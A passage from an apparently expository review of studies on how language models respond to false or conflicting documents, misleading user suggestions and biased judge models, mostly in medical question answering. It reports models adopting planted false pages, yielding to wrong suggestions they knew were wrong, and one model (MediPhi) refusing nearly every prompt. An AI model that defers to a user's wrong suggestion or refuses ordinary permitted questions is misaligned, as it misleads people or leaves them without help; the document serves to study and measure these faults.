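| Correct document: right answer turned wrong | 141 | 20 |
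| Incorrect document: right answer turned wrong | 421 | 242 |

Given the correct document, Llama made 276 errors, of which 141 were disrupted answers. Llama and Meditron3-8B differed most in this type of error. The correct document disrupted about 20% of Llama's right answers and less than 3% of Meditron3-8B's.

For Llama, as for Meditron3-8B, being misled has a lower rate than over-reliance but a much higher count.

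The number of misled answers is less certain than the other numbers. Zhang and colleagues also report that the incorrect document changed 40.3% of Llama's answers and 23.5% of Meditron3-8B's from right to wrong. Those percentages would give 371 and 216 instances instead of 421 and 242. The journal version has the same mismatch.

Another pair of figures nearby is probably swapped. When the prompt contained both documents with the correct one first, Meditron3-8B reportedly switched to the correct answer in 8.8% of cases and to the incorrect one in 6.0%. Those switches would have raised its accuracy by 2.8 points, but its accuracy fell by 2.8 points. Even with the lower counts, each model was misled more than twice as often as it stayed wrong despite the correct document.

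### What a lean towards "no" does to the scores

The true answer is "no" for 676 of the 920 instances. A model that answered "no" to everything would therefore score 73.5% with the incorrect document, more than any of the eight models tested. Its vulnerability would be zero, because no incorrect document could mislead it. Its over-reliance would be 100%, because it would never correct its answer on the 244 instances where the truth is "yes". A model that only leans towards "no" gets part of this benefit, so its accuracy with incorrect documents can be mistaken for resistance to them.

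In the smallest pair, Zhang and colleagues credit BioMed-Llama-3.2-1B with resisting the incorrect document because it scored 9.2 points higher than its general counterpart. But the general model's score of 26.0% is almost the same as the 26.5% a model would get by always answering "yes", and the researchers note that the general model did mostly answer "yes" when given the correct document. The medical model could have gained those 9.2 points just by answering "no" more often.

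The team does not break the results down by true answer, but its macro F1 scores make this possible. Macro F1 averages one score for "yes" and one for "no". If R_yes and R_no are the numbers of right answers on the two kinds of question, and E is the total number of errors, then

Macro F1 = ½ × [2R_yes / (2R_yes + E) + 2R_no / (2R_no + E)]

The accuracy score gives E and the sum of R_yes and R_no, and usually only one way of splitting that sum fits the published macro F1. For Llama with the incorrect document, two splits fit. The table shows the resulting accuracy with the incorrect document, and its last column shows the score each model would get if half the true answers were "yes".

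| Model | Truth "no", page supports "yes" | Truth "yes", page supports "no" | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 20% or 32% | 89% or 54% | 54% or 43% |
| Meditron3-8B (medical) | 67% | 43% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 59% | 56% |
| Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B (medical) | 39% | 47% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 66% | 65% |

Meditron3-8B's advantage over Llama comes entirely from questions whose true answer is "no". When the true answer was "yes" and the page denied it, Meditron3-8B did worse than Llama under either possible split. With an equal mix of answers, its 23-point lead would shrink to about 12 points or about one, depending on which split is right. The result for the Qwen pair would hardly change, because the medical model resisted false pages less well than the general model whether the true answer was "yes" or "no". GPT-4o resisted false pages about equally well in both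 cases.

When given the correct document, Llama still leans towards "yes" and Meditron3-8B towards "no". Nearly all of Llama's 276 errors were "yes" answers to questions where the truth and the document were both "no". About 58 of Meditron3-8B's 82 errors were the reverse. If the questions were evenly split between "yes" and "no" answers, Meditron3-8B's lead with the correct document would fall from 21 points to about seven.

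A medical model's lean towards "no" may be reasonable, since many of the questions ask whether a remedy works, and a person who knows medicine would doubt most claims about crystals or magnetic wrist straps. But this doubt applies whether or not the page is reliable. Even with a correct page in the prompt, Meditron3-8B answered "no" to about 24% of the questions whose true answer was "yes".

### The same pair with a different prompt format

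Han and colleagues ran the same two 8B models on the same questions and documents, and the medical model's lead was much smaller.

| Document in the prompt | Medical model's lead, original study | Medical model's lead, re-run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 points | 7.1 points |
| Correct | 21.1 points | 7.6 points |
| Incorrect | 23.0 points | 8.6 points |
| Both, correct first | 20.0 points | 8.0 points |
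| Both, incorrect first | 25.4 points | 9.8 points |

In the re-run, the medical model Meditron3-8B was 7.1 points ahead of Llama without any document, and adding documents increased its lead by less than three points. The incorrect page lowered Meditron3-8B's accuracy by 40.6 points, almost as much as Llama's 42.1.

The main known difference is the prompt format. Han and colleagues ended every prompt with the cue "Answer:" and, for models that support it, wrapped the text in the markers that set off a user's chat message. The templates that Zhang and colleagues printed have neither, and any document comes last. If Zhang and colleagues used these templates exactly as printed, the models were choosing between "yes" and "no" at the end of a web page, where they might be more likely to continue the page than to answer the question. A general bias towards one of the two words could then have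 a large effect.

Neither team tested the cue and the chat markers separately, so this explanation is unconfirmed, but the format does seem to have affected both models. With the correct page, Llama's accuracy was 82.8% in the re-run, compared with 70.0% in the original study. The page now improved its accuracy instead of lowering it, so the prompt format may have caused many of the 141 disrupted answers. With the incorrect page, Meditron3-8B fell from 60.8% to 42.8%, while Llama fell only from 37.8% to 34.2%.

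One difference between the models remained when the format changed. In the original study, Llama's probabilities stayed close to 1 even when the page was false, while Meditron3-8B became less certain. Han and colleagues likewise found that with the incorrect page, Meditron3-8B's calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was 0.316, compared with 0.535 for Llama. However, Meditron3-8B's lower confidence would not have helped a user spot its wrong answers. With the incorrect page, its right answers had higher confidence than its wrong ones in 48.7% of pairings, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

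### Misleading suggestions in exam questions

Most other studies compare medical models with unrelated general ones, so they can't isolate the effect of medical training, but they do test other kinds of misleading text. *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities* (Manczak, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested three general models and two sizes of MedGemma, Google's medical version of Gemma, on 1,273 four-option MedQA questions. In some runs, the first prompt suggested a wrong option. In others, the user suggested a wrong option or added misleading text after the model had answered.

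The table gives the relative change in accuracy. For example, the 50% fall for Claude Sonnet 4 in the last column means its accuracy fell from 91.2% to 45.6%.

| Model | Accuracy at the start | Wrong option suggested in first prompt | Asked to think again | Wrong option suggested after answering | Misleading text after answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5% | −0.4% | −0.5% | −3.2% | −33.2% |
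| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.5% | −1.0% | −0.6% | −3.8% | −44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.2% | −2.1% | −7.2% | −46.7% | −50.0% |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 84.7% | −6.9% | −0.4% | −18.3% | −32.8% |
| MedGemma 4B (medical) | 64.2% | −17.3% | −0.1% | −15.5% | −37.6% |

The medical models were easier to sway than the general ones when the first prompt contained the suggestion. When the suggestion came after they had answered, they were easier to sway than the GPT models but much harder to sway than Claude. When given misleading text, MedGemma 27B lost about as much of its accuracy as GPT-4.1 and less than the other two general models. No ranking of medical and general models holds across all of these columns.

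The request to think again is a control because it contains no false information. MedGemma's accuracy hardly changed after this request, so its losses in the other columns came from the suggestions and the added text. Claude lost accuracy even when the user only asked it to check its assumptions, so instability accounts for some of its larger losses.

Models sometimes followed a wrong suggestion even when they had the medical knowledge to answer correctly. One question described a hepatitis A outbreak and asked what share of infected people died. MedGemma 27B correctly calculated 4%. But the user had said that an answer checker expected "25%", while warning that the checker could be wrong, and the model chose 25%. Across the whole test, this kind of suggestion lowered MedGemma's accuracy from 84.7% to 40.1%, while GPT-4.1 still scored 85.4%.

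The misleading text also differs from the false pages in *HealthContradict*. Manczak and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write medically accurate passages that supported the second most likely option without contradicting the right answer. A model that switches its answer after reading one has given too much weight to true but misleading information. The three general models, but not MedGemma, also received a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) with strong instructions to put truth first. The team reports that the prompt made no significant difference.

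### False statements in clinical notes

Omar and colleagues (2026) compared a larger range of models in *The Lancet Digital Health*. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center, they tested 20 general and medical models with 3.4 million prompts based on hospital discharge notes, invented cases and social media posts. Doctors had added a false recommendation to each real discharge note, such as drinking a glass of cold milk every day to soothe the oesophagus. The models had to find the medically incorrect information.

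In Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements*, GPT-4o accepted only 10.6% of the false statements, while several models, including some medical ones, did much worse. Dennstädt takes these results to refute the idea that further medical training automatically makes a model safer than a larger general one. However, the models differed in size as well as training. The trade summary *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted over 45% of the false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted under 25%. Dennstädt lists Gemma-3-4b-it, a small general model, among those that accepted over 60%. If the medical models were also mostly small, their size could explain much of their poor performance.

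MediPhi, a medical model, accepted none of the false statements, but only because it refused to answer almost every prompt. Ranking the models by acceptance alone would therefore put it first. Across the models, the acceptance rate was 46.1% for false statements in discharge notes and 8.9% for those from Reddit, which suggests that both general and medical models may accept false statements too readily when they are written in clinical prose.

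Accepting a false statement in this test differs from adopting false context, because the task was to find errors rather than answer a question, and there was no closed-book answer to establish the models' prior knowledge. A model that fails to flag the advice about milk might still give the right treatment if asked for it. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) draws this distinction and introduces a benchmark, MedMisBench, to test whether a model's medical judgement stays correct when misleading information surrounds the question.

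*CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested three medical models and ten general ones in 15 languages. One test adds a confident suggestion in favour of a wrong option, for instance that many clinicians now prefer it. The paper averages the results with those of two other tests, one built on nonsensical questions and one where the right choice was "none of the above". On this average, the medical models generally did worse than the large open models and the commercial ones. The average does not show how much of the gap came from the misleading suggestion.

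In *CLINIC*, the medical and general models differed most clearly in how often they declined to answer. Ghosh and colleagues told each model not to answer if it was unsure, then measured how often it declined instead of giving a wrong answer. In Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali, the three medical models declined in 40% to 42% of cases, while three smaller general models declined in 71% to 91%. Size can't explain this gap, since the medical models were larger. The gap might come from medical training that rewards picking an option on exam questions, but the study did not test this.

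The team also reports that the medical models had the lowest scores for resisting a user's mistaken beliefs. The published scores only partly support this. In widely used languages, the medical model UltraMedical scored 0.033, slightly above GPT-4o-mini at 0.031, and a small general model scored lowest, at 0.008.

### Rewording without misleading text

A model that changes its answer when a question is reworded has not shown that it trusts false documents. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) measured this instability in seven general and nine medical models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini reworded each of 200 medical exam and diagnosis questions in ten ways, for example by expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. Software, judge models and a clinician then checked that the meaning was the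 same, which left 1,761 rewordings.

Medical training did not consistently make the models more or less stable. Several medical models were among the most stable, but strong general models were competitive with them. Accuracy on the original questions was also mixed. The general model Llama 3.1 8B and the medical model Meditron3-8B both scored 80% on the diagnosis questions, but Llama scored 66% on the exam questions and Meditron3 scored 59%. A medical version of Qwen3-8B scored 72% on the exam questions, compared with 56% for the general version.

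Alkaeed and colleagues also found that Meditron3-8B's average confidence on the diagnosis questions was 0.68, compared with 0.80 for Llama, although the two were equally accurate. Meditron's lower confidence when given false pages in the *HealthContradict* experiments may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to assign less extreme probabilities.

The effect of further training on a model's leaning is clearest in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026), which compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with an UltraMedical version of Llama-3.1-8B. Both models had to judge whether a word in a sentence from a patient record was jargon that a layperson would be unlikely to understand. The correct answer was yes for exactly half of the 2,990 items. The general model scored 58.8% and the medical one 53.1%.

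When only one model was wrong, the medical model had almost always labelled an ordinary word as jargon (367 of 368 cases), while the general model had almost always missed jargon (196 of 197). Which model scores higher therefore depends on the share of items that are jargon. If that share had been 73.5%, matching the share of "no" answers in *HealthContradict*, the medical model would have scored about three points higher than the general one instead of nearly six points lower.

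Keng and Sun then closed the gap without retraining the medical model, by adjusting how much individual parts of it contributed to its answer. This suggests that the model still had the relevant knowledge and had mainly become too likely to label a word as jargon. The test included no conflicting document, so it does not measure resistance to false context, but it does show that further medical training can shift a model's yes/no answers enough to reverse a comparison.

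### Instruction tuning, size and age

Zhang and colleagues suggest that Meditron3-8B resisted false pages better than Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B because it had been instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow users' requests. This might help explain the difference between the two medical models, but they also started from different general models. Instruction tuning does not explain why medical training lowered resistance in the Qwen pair. The team does not list the general Qwen2.5-7B as instruction-tuned either, yet it scored 13.2 points higher than Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B when given the incorrect page.

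To isolate the effect of medical training, a study would need to compare several pairs of models that differ only in that training, using the same chat format, an equal mix of "yes" and "no" answers, and an irrelevant page as a control. None of the studies here does all of this. They are also all about medicine, so they can't show whether further training on legal, financial or programming text would have similar effects.

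A medical model can also fall behind as general models improve. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the starting point for Meditron3-8B, dates from 2024. Han and colleagues tested four newer general models under the same conditions. With the correct page, all four scored higher (92.0% to 95.2%) than Meditron3-8B (90.4%). With the incorrect page, two scored higher and two lower. Qwen3-8B, which is about the same size as Meditron3-8B and has no special medical training, did better than it in all five conditions. Its lead with the incorrect page was 13.4 points, larger than the 8.6-point gap between Meditron3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

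## Classifying written answers when sources disagree

Most of the experiments so far reduce a model's reply to one short answer, such as "yes", a name or an option letter. A chatbot with a search tool usually writes several sentences and can include both sides of a disagreement. Its answer can misdescribe the disagreement even when every fact in it comes from a source. Testers therefore need to label how the model presented the conflict as well as which side it took.

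### Five faulty answers to one question

*WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from contradictions that Wikipedia's editors had flagged. In one example, passage A says that three monks know the secret recipe of the liqueur Chartreuse, while passage B says that two do. The benchmark treats the passages as equally trustworthy, so a good answer gives both numbers and says that they conflict.

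The table shows five invented answers that fall short of this. The last column applies the benchmark's grading rules to them.

| Answer | Fault | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| "Two monks know the recipe." | Reports one side only | Partially correct |
| "Three monks know the recipe, and only two monks know it." | Blends incompatible claims | Incorrect |
| "Three monks knew the recipe until one died, leaving two." | Invents a reconciliation | Incorrect |
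| "The passages disagree: A gives two monks and B gives three." | Credits claims to the wrong source | Probably correct |
| "The exact number is uncertain, but it is two or three." | Doesn't say that the sources disagree | Incorrect |

The third answer may be the most misleading, because it reads smoothly and gives the reader no reason to check. The fourth would probably pass because the rules allow extra inaccuracies that don't contradict the main answer, but a reader who wanted to follow the better source would get the wrong number.

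The faults also overlap. "Two monks know the recipe" both reports one side and hides the disagreement, so annotators need either a rule for which label takes priority or permission to use several. *MemToC* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between a model's prior knowledge and the output of its tools, avoids this problem by recording acknowledgement of the conflict as a separate outcome. Its annotators generally preferred answers that stated the disagreement to answers that chose a source without mentioning it. When neither source was right, they preferred a statement of uncertainty to an unexplained refusal.

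Wrong attribution matters most in long reports with many citations. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) describes agents that write fluent reports whose citations look valid but do not support the claims. It also cites a finding that such agents often give one-sided, overconfident answers to debate-style questions.

### Contradictions between Wikipedia passages

To build the benchmark, Hou and colleagues checked 261 of the editors' inconsistency tags and judged 130 valid. They turned these into 253 questions, each with two contradictory passages and two answers. In 36% of the cases, finding the contradiction takes some reasoning. For example, one passage says how many people survived the sinking of the *Lusitania*, while the other says only how many were aboard and how many died.

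An answer is correct if it gives both positions, shows that they conflict and doesn't favour either. It is partially correct if it gives only one position, or gives both but favours one. It is incorrect if it matches neither position or combines them as though both could be true.

Two authors graded each answer that five models gave to a sample of the questions. They dropped seven questions whose contradictions were unclear, which left 48. When simply told to answer from the passages, the models answered correctly only 2.1% to 10.4% of the time. Between 81.3% and 93.8% of their answers were partially correct, mostly because the models relied on a single passage.

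An instruction to take conflicting information into account raised Llama-3-70B's score from 10.4% to 43.8%, but GPT-4's only from 6.3% to 10.4%. Yet when asked directly whether the passages contradicted each other, GPT-4 identified the conflict and explained it reasonably in about 88% of cases, so its main difficulty was in writing the answer.

The team also rewrote the passages to remove the contradictions and asked the models to look for conflicts again. GPT-4 classified only 44% of the rewritten pairs as consistent and reported nonexistent conflicts in the rest. A benchmark containing only contradictions can't detect this fault, because a model that always reported a conflict would score well on it.

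The middle grade is also too broad to show which errors a model makes. It covers most of the answers and doesn't separate those that leave out one passage from those that report both and argue for one. The second kind may be more helpful. On a factual matter such as the number of monks, at least one passage is presumably wrong or out of date, and a sound reason for preferring the other would help the reader.

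These models are now old, but newer ones can still give one-sided answers. Sun and colleagues used material from the same benchmark in multiple-choice questions with two correct options, one for each passage. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 out of 100 when both passages were plausible. Because the scoring gives partial credit, a model that always chose only one of the two correct options would score about 67.

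### An expected answer for each kind of disagreement

In Cattan and colleagues' CONFLICTS dataset, the expected answer depends on whether and how the search results disagree. The dataset covers outdated sources, false sources and differences of opinion, but it also includes 161 questions on which the results agree and 115 on which they complement each other. When the results agree, the model should answer directly, without suggesting doubt. When they complement each other, it should combine them without presenting them as a debate.

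For example, the world's biggest airport by land area is in Saudi Arabia, but the busiest by passenger numbers is Atlanta's. An answer that gives only the Saudi airport is incomplete, and one that presents the two facts as a dispute is misleading. Historians do disagree about where the hot dog comes from, so an answer to that question should describe the debate.

Two annotators with linguistic training classified each set of search results independently and then discussed their differences, and a third expert reviewed the result. For example, the annotators classified sources as complementary if one person could reasonably agree with all of them. To save reading time, the annotators could also see an answer that Gemini 1.5 Pro had generated from each source, but they were told to treat it only as a hint.

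When the team gave the six model configurations an ordinary prompt, their written responses included the correct answer in 87% to 92% of the cases that had one, and the sources supported 90% to 99% of their factual sentences. But only 59% to 68% of the responses handled the disagreement between sources as expected. Many of these faults would not have shown up in the factual scores alone.

The next table shows the share of answers that met the expectation when Gemini 2.5 Flash ran with reasoning on. The last column comes from a manual analysis of 40 of the model's failures.

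| Search results | Ordinary prompt | Model classifies the disagreement first | Model receives the correct type | Most common fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% | Needless hedging |
| Complement each other | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% | Only one of several valid answers |
| Include outdated or false sources | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% | Needless hedging about outdated figures |
| Differ in opinion or findings | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% | One viewpoint, or a strong lean towards one |

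The model too often gave a definite answer on questions that are really debated, and too often hedged on questions with a clear answer. A general instruction to mention conflicts would probably reduce the first error but increase the second. Classifying the disagreement first doubled the score on differences of opinion, but lowered it by nearly four points where the results agreed.

The gains in the fourth column are harder to interpret. A judge model graded every answer, using different criteria for each type of disagreement. Giving the tested model the correct type therefore also gave it information about how the judge would grade its answer. In practice, a model would have to identify the type itself, and the best model in the study did so correctly only 65.3% of the time.

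Newer work addresses both parts of this scheme. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) reuses the categories and the classification prompt to identify the type of disagreement. *ConflictScore* (2026) examines the answers, using reports of up to three paragraphs that models write from a set of documents. One prompt requests only a concise report, and another adds an instruction to hedge and acknowledge conflicting views. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) lists consistency across sources, support from the evidence, and completeness as the three requirements for a good report.

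### Labelling the step that failed

A developer cannot tell from any of these labels what to repair. Suppose a research agent, a model that runs its own searches over several steps, answers "Two monks know the recipe." It may have found only passage B, or found both passages and left one out. The answer is the same in both cases, but the first calls for better searching and the second for better use of the evidence.

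Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doctor-RAG*, label the earliest step that went wrong. Their system starts from a complete record of an agent's searches, retrieved documents and reasoning, and sorts each failure in this order:

1. If the answer is right but in the wrong form, it is a format error.
2. If the answer is wrong although the agent had found enough evidence, it is a reasoning error.
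3. If evidence is missing although the agent made a sensible search, it is a retriever error.
4. If evidence is missing because the search itself was misguided, for example because it named the wrong person, it is a search error.

The system then keeps the steps before the failure and redoes the rest. This can save a lot of work, but the scheme was not designed for conflicts. It treats evidence as sufficient if the documents contain the facts needed for the correct answer, even if one of them is false. An agent that adopts the false document's answer therefore gets the same label as one that makes a reasoning error. The system also diagnoses only answers that don't match a reference answer, so it skips correct answers that don't mention a disagreement between the documents.

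*DRNOISE* (2026) tests conflicts more directly by adding one plausible document that explicitly states a conflicting answer, while keeping the task, the true records and the search tools the same. In one test with GPT-5.4, accuracy fell by 48 points. Under an answer label, these failures would count as wrong answers that match the planted document. If an agent comes across the true evidence but stops at the easy answer instead of working through the records, as the study says can happen, the failing step is the decision to stop.

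Labelling errors by the step that failed can also show where most errors start. In *R2VC*, Dixit and Pandey (2026) classified 250 errors of a fact-checking system by hand. The most common were failures to retrieve the right evidence, usually because the system had found a page about the wrong person or thing. The system was also most overconfident in these cases. For future work, they propose a longer list of categories that puts conflict between sources under insufficient or ambiguous evidence. That category describes the evidence, so it would not show what the system did wrong with it.

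A tester can record both kinds of label, but the failing step is harder to identify. Jiao and colleagues' diagnosis model agreed with the labels of a larger model, Qwen3.5-Plus, in 81.3% of cases. Agreement was 94.9% for format errors but only 62.0% for search errors, which require a judgement about why evidence was missing. The diagnosis model was trained on labels from Qwen3.5-Plus, so these figures measure how well one model imitates the other. Repairs succeeded in 22.1% of cases when the two models agreed on the diagnosis and in 10.5% when they did not. This is some indirect evidence that the labels are useful, although the cases they agreed on may have been easier to repair.

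### How well annotators agree

If two people often label the same answer differently, the resulting error profile depends on who did the labelling. Researchers usually measure this with Cohen's kappa, which compares the agreement between two annotators with the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which they agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but in the same proportions as before. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

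Suppose two annotators agree on 90 of 100 answers. If each uses two labels equally often, they would agree on half the answers by chance, and kappa is 0.80. If each gives 80 answers one label and 20 the other, chance agreement rises to 68% and kappa falls to 0.69. A high kappa is therefore harder to reach when most answers get the same label, as they do with "partially correct" in *WikiContradict*.

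*ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects conflicts before it answers. The table below also includes the paper's comparison of GPT-4o's grades with people's.

| Study | What they labelled | Who labelled | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | 1,375 answers: correct, partially correct or incorrect | Two authors for each answer | 0.58 to 0.88, depending on the prompt |
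| *MemToC* | The best response in 100 conflicts | Two annotators | 0.785 |
| Sun and colleagues | 50 answers: correct, partially correct or incorrect | Two annotators | 0.90 |
| Sun and colleagues | The same 50 answers | GPT-4o and people | 0.79 |
| Wang and colleagues, *ConflictRAG* | 200 answers | GPT-4o and people | 0.74 |

Most of these figures indicate substantial agreement by the usual conventions. They can't be used to rank the schemes, because the questions and the mix of labels differ. Agreement also doesn't prove that the labels are right, since two annotators who follow the same flawed rule will agree.

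Some disagreement may also come from the material. Liu and Roth review evidence that annotators often differ because a text is ambiguous or because their backgrounds differ, and that a single "gold" label hides this. For example, it can be hard to decide whether two sources express rival or complementary opinions. The *ConflictRAG* classifier, which sorted conflicts into factual, temporal and opinion types, likewise did worst on opinions. If researchers published each annotator's label alongside the final one, readers could see which faults depend on a contested judgement.

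### Judge models that grade from their own knowledge

Grading thousands of answers by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers often use a judge model. The judge usually receives the question, the answer and a reference answer, and decides whether the two answers match. If the reference contradicts the judge's prior knowledge, the judge faces the same kind of conflict as the models it grades.

Sun and colleagues ran into this problem when they used GPT-4o to grade free-text answers. In one case, a deliberately absurd passage recommended treating toothache at home with sandpaper and motor oil. The question was whether a toothache can be treated without a dentist, and the reference answer was "Yes." The tested model repeated the passage's advice, including its claim that most tooth pain is easy to treat at home. GPT-4o marked the answer incorrect because the advice was dangerous, although its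 task was to check whether the answer matched the reference.

The experiment used only 50 answers, so the gap between a kappa of 0.79 and one of 0.90 would come to about three answers if chance agreement were 40%. After reading the disagreements, the team attributes them to GPT-4o's prior knowledge, but doesn't report how many fit that description. However, the team tried several grading prompts and kept the one that agreed best with people, so a less carefully chosen prompt might do worse.

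Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested the bias on a much larger scale. They took questions from four datasets and replaced the reference answers with wrong ones. For each question, they prepared one candidate answer that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement. Thirteen judge models then graded both candidates against each reference. A judge that followed the reference would be equally accurate with either one.

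Some replacements were random names or terms of the same type, and others were plausible wrong answers written by GPT-5. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy six judges lost on science exam questions (SciQ) and on questions that include current affairs (FreshQA).

| Judge | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | FreshQA, random | FreshQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8 | 13.2 | 26.2 | 1.4 |
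| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.6 | 15.7 | 16.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 49.3 | 19.1 | 28.4 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 13.8 | 3.5 | 3.8 | −0.1 |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 22.0 | 32.8 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 0.3 |

With random replacements on SciQ, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. A judge that rejected every answer would score 50%, and the most common failure was wrongly rejecting answers that matched the replacement. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy fell further, to 35.1%. To score that low, it must also have accepted at least 30% of the answers that contradicted the reference it had received.

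The large drops in accuracy came from references that were often absurd, such as a person with no connection to football as the answer to a question about goalkeepers. A judge might reasonably treat such a reference as a data error. The plausible replacements are closer to what a tester would meet in practice, and they reduced accuracy much less. Judges' accuracy also fell less on fast-changing facts than on stable ones, which is encouraging for tests that use recent documents to correct outdated answers.

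Lee and colleagues attribute the failures to the judges' prior knowledge. To test this, they chose questions that a judge had answered wrongly and replaced the original reference with the judge's own wrong answer. The loss of accuracy almost disappeared. But the judge graded about equally well with the original reference, which contradicted its answer, so disagreement alone is not enough to cause the failure. The judges may have been unsure of these answers, or recognised the right one when they saw it. The bias seems to require a firm belief, an implausible reference, or both.

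Sun and colleagues suggest that more advanced models could make the problem worse, because GPT-5.2 had trouble ignoring plausible passages in their main experiments, but they didn't test GPT-5.2 as a judge. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points in any of the eight comparisons by Lee and colleagues, which suggests the opposite, at least for short factual answers. But many published error profiles rely on GPT-4o or older judges, and the bias could be substantial in those profiles.

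### How a biased judge changes an error profile

A judge that grades from its own knowledge misgrades some error types more than others. When a document is false and the reference is true, the judge's knowledge usually agrees with the reference, so the judge should be fairly good at recognising answers that adopt the false context. It is more likely to misgrade answers when the document correctly updates an outdated belief that the judge shares with the tested model.

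In a hypothetical test, a model answers 100 questions wrongly without context. With a correct document, it gets 70 right, repeats its old answer on 20 and gives a new wrong answer on 10. The judge in this example rejects a fifth of the right answers because they contradict its own knowledge, and accepts a tenth of the repeated answers because they agree with it.

| Outcome | True number | Number the judge reports |
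|---|---|---|
| Corrected answer | 70 | 58 |
| Ignored evidence | 20 | 18 |
| Incorrect update | 10 | 24 |

The 14 right answers that the judge rejected differ from the model's old answers, so they are counted as incorrect updates. The model actually ignored evidence twice as often as it made an incorrect update. The judge's profile shows incorrect updates as the larger problem, so a developer using it would try to improve the model's reading when the model mostly needs to stop repeating old answers.

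Judges can also mislabel faults in how an answer presents a conflict. Hou and colleagues used Llama-3-70B as a judge and found that its labels matched human labels on 85.4% of answers. For four of the five tested models, the share it marked correct was within about two points of the human figure. For Mistral-7B, it marked 39.6% correct, compared with 20.8% for human graders. Mistral often gave both answers with an attempt to reconcile them, and the judge marked this as properly reporting the conflict. When the same judge graded all 253 questions, Mistral came first with 50.6%, ahead of Llama-3-70B with 45.8%. On the sample that people had graded, Llama had scored more than twice as high as Mistral.

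### Remedies for judge bias

Changing the judge's instructions helps a little. Lee and colleagues tried four kinds of prompt with GPT-4o. Telling the judge more directly to follow the reference reduced the loss of accuracy in all eight comparisons, but on SciQ with random replacements the loss only fell from 48.7 points to 34.1. Adding worked examples had mixed results. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the loss with plausible replacements in all four datasets. With random replacements, it increased the loss in three of them, including SciQ, where the loss rose to 66.2 points. Taking the most common verdict from several rounds of reasoning didn't solve the problem either.

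Changing the judge had a larger effect. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B lost far less accuracy than the standard version, and GPT-5 lost almost none. Lee and colleagues also propose training judges on examples where the reference contradicts what the judges know, but did not test this.

Other biases need their own checks. Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o might favour their *ConflictRAG* system because its answers included notes about conflicts. When they removed the notes and had GPT-4o grade the answers again, the scores fell by 2.2 to 2.5 percentage points. The system would still lead by at least 3.1 points even if its rivals had gained nothing from their format. The check can't fully separate a preference for format from the value of the notes, because explaining a conflict gives the reader more information.

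Sun and colleagues avoided using a judge by making most of their tasks multiple choice. This makes grading reliable, but a model that picks from a list can't invent a reconciliation or credit a claim to the wrong source. To measure those faults, testers still need written answers and some human grading. Cattan and colleagues checked their judge against people on 100 answers and found it right 89% of the time. The Mistral result suggests that testers should do this check separately for each model and each error label, because a judge can be accurate overall and still consistently misgrade one model's habit.

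## Experiments that make models rely more or less on context

A developer can use an error profile to find the most common fault, but fixing that fault can make another one worse. Several teams have changed how much models rely on context and measured which errors rose as others fell.

### Fewer repeated answers, more misread passages

In *FaithfulRAG*, Zhang and colleagues compared other researchers' methods for keeping a model's answers close to its context. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct passages in which a wrong answer replaced the right one, and counted the replacement as correct. The model makes an over-confidence error when it repeats the answer it gives without the passage, and an incorrect-match error when it takes some other wrong answer from the passage.

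Three of the methods change only the prompt. The opinion prompt presents the passage as a narrator's statement and asks what the narrator thinks. ATTR is a variant from the same researchers, and KRE has the model play a role. Two more, CAD and COIECD, change how the model generates words. The table gives each type of error as a share of all answers on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions.

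| Method | Over-confidence | Incorrect match | Other errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 16.4% | 7.1% | 7.0% | 30.5% |
| Opinion prompt | 10.0% | 10.1% | 6.5% | 26.6% |
| ATTR prompt | 12.2% | 12.5% | 5.5% | 30.2% |
| KRE prompt | 9.0% | 14.1% | 14.9% | 38.0% |
| CAD | 10.7% | 12.5% | 5.5% | 28.7% |
| COIECD | 7.2% | 20.2% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| FaithfulRAG | 9.0% | 3.1% | 3.4% | 15.5% |

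All five existing methods reduced over-confidence errors and increased incorrect-match errors. The paper's main text exaggerates the effect of prompting by giving KRE's 9% and 14.1% as the general result, when the other two prompts averaged 11.1% and 11.3%. The paper's detailed table also swaps the error breakdowns of those two prompts, so the rows above follow its totals. For changed decoding, the paper reports 9% and 16.4%, the averages for CAD and COIECD.

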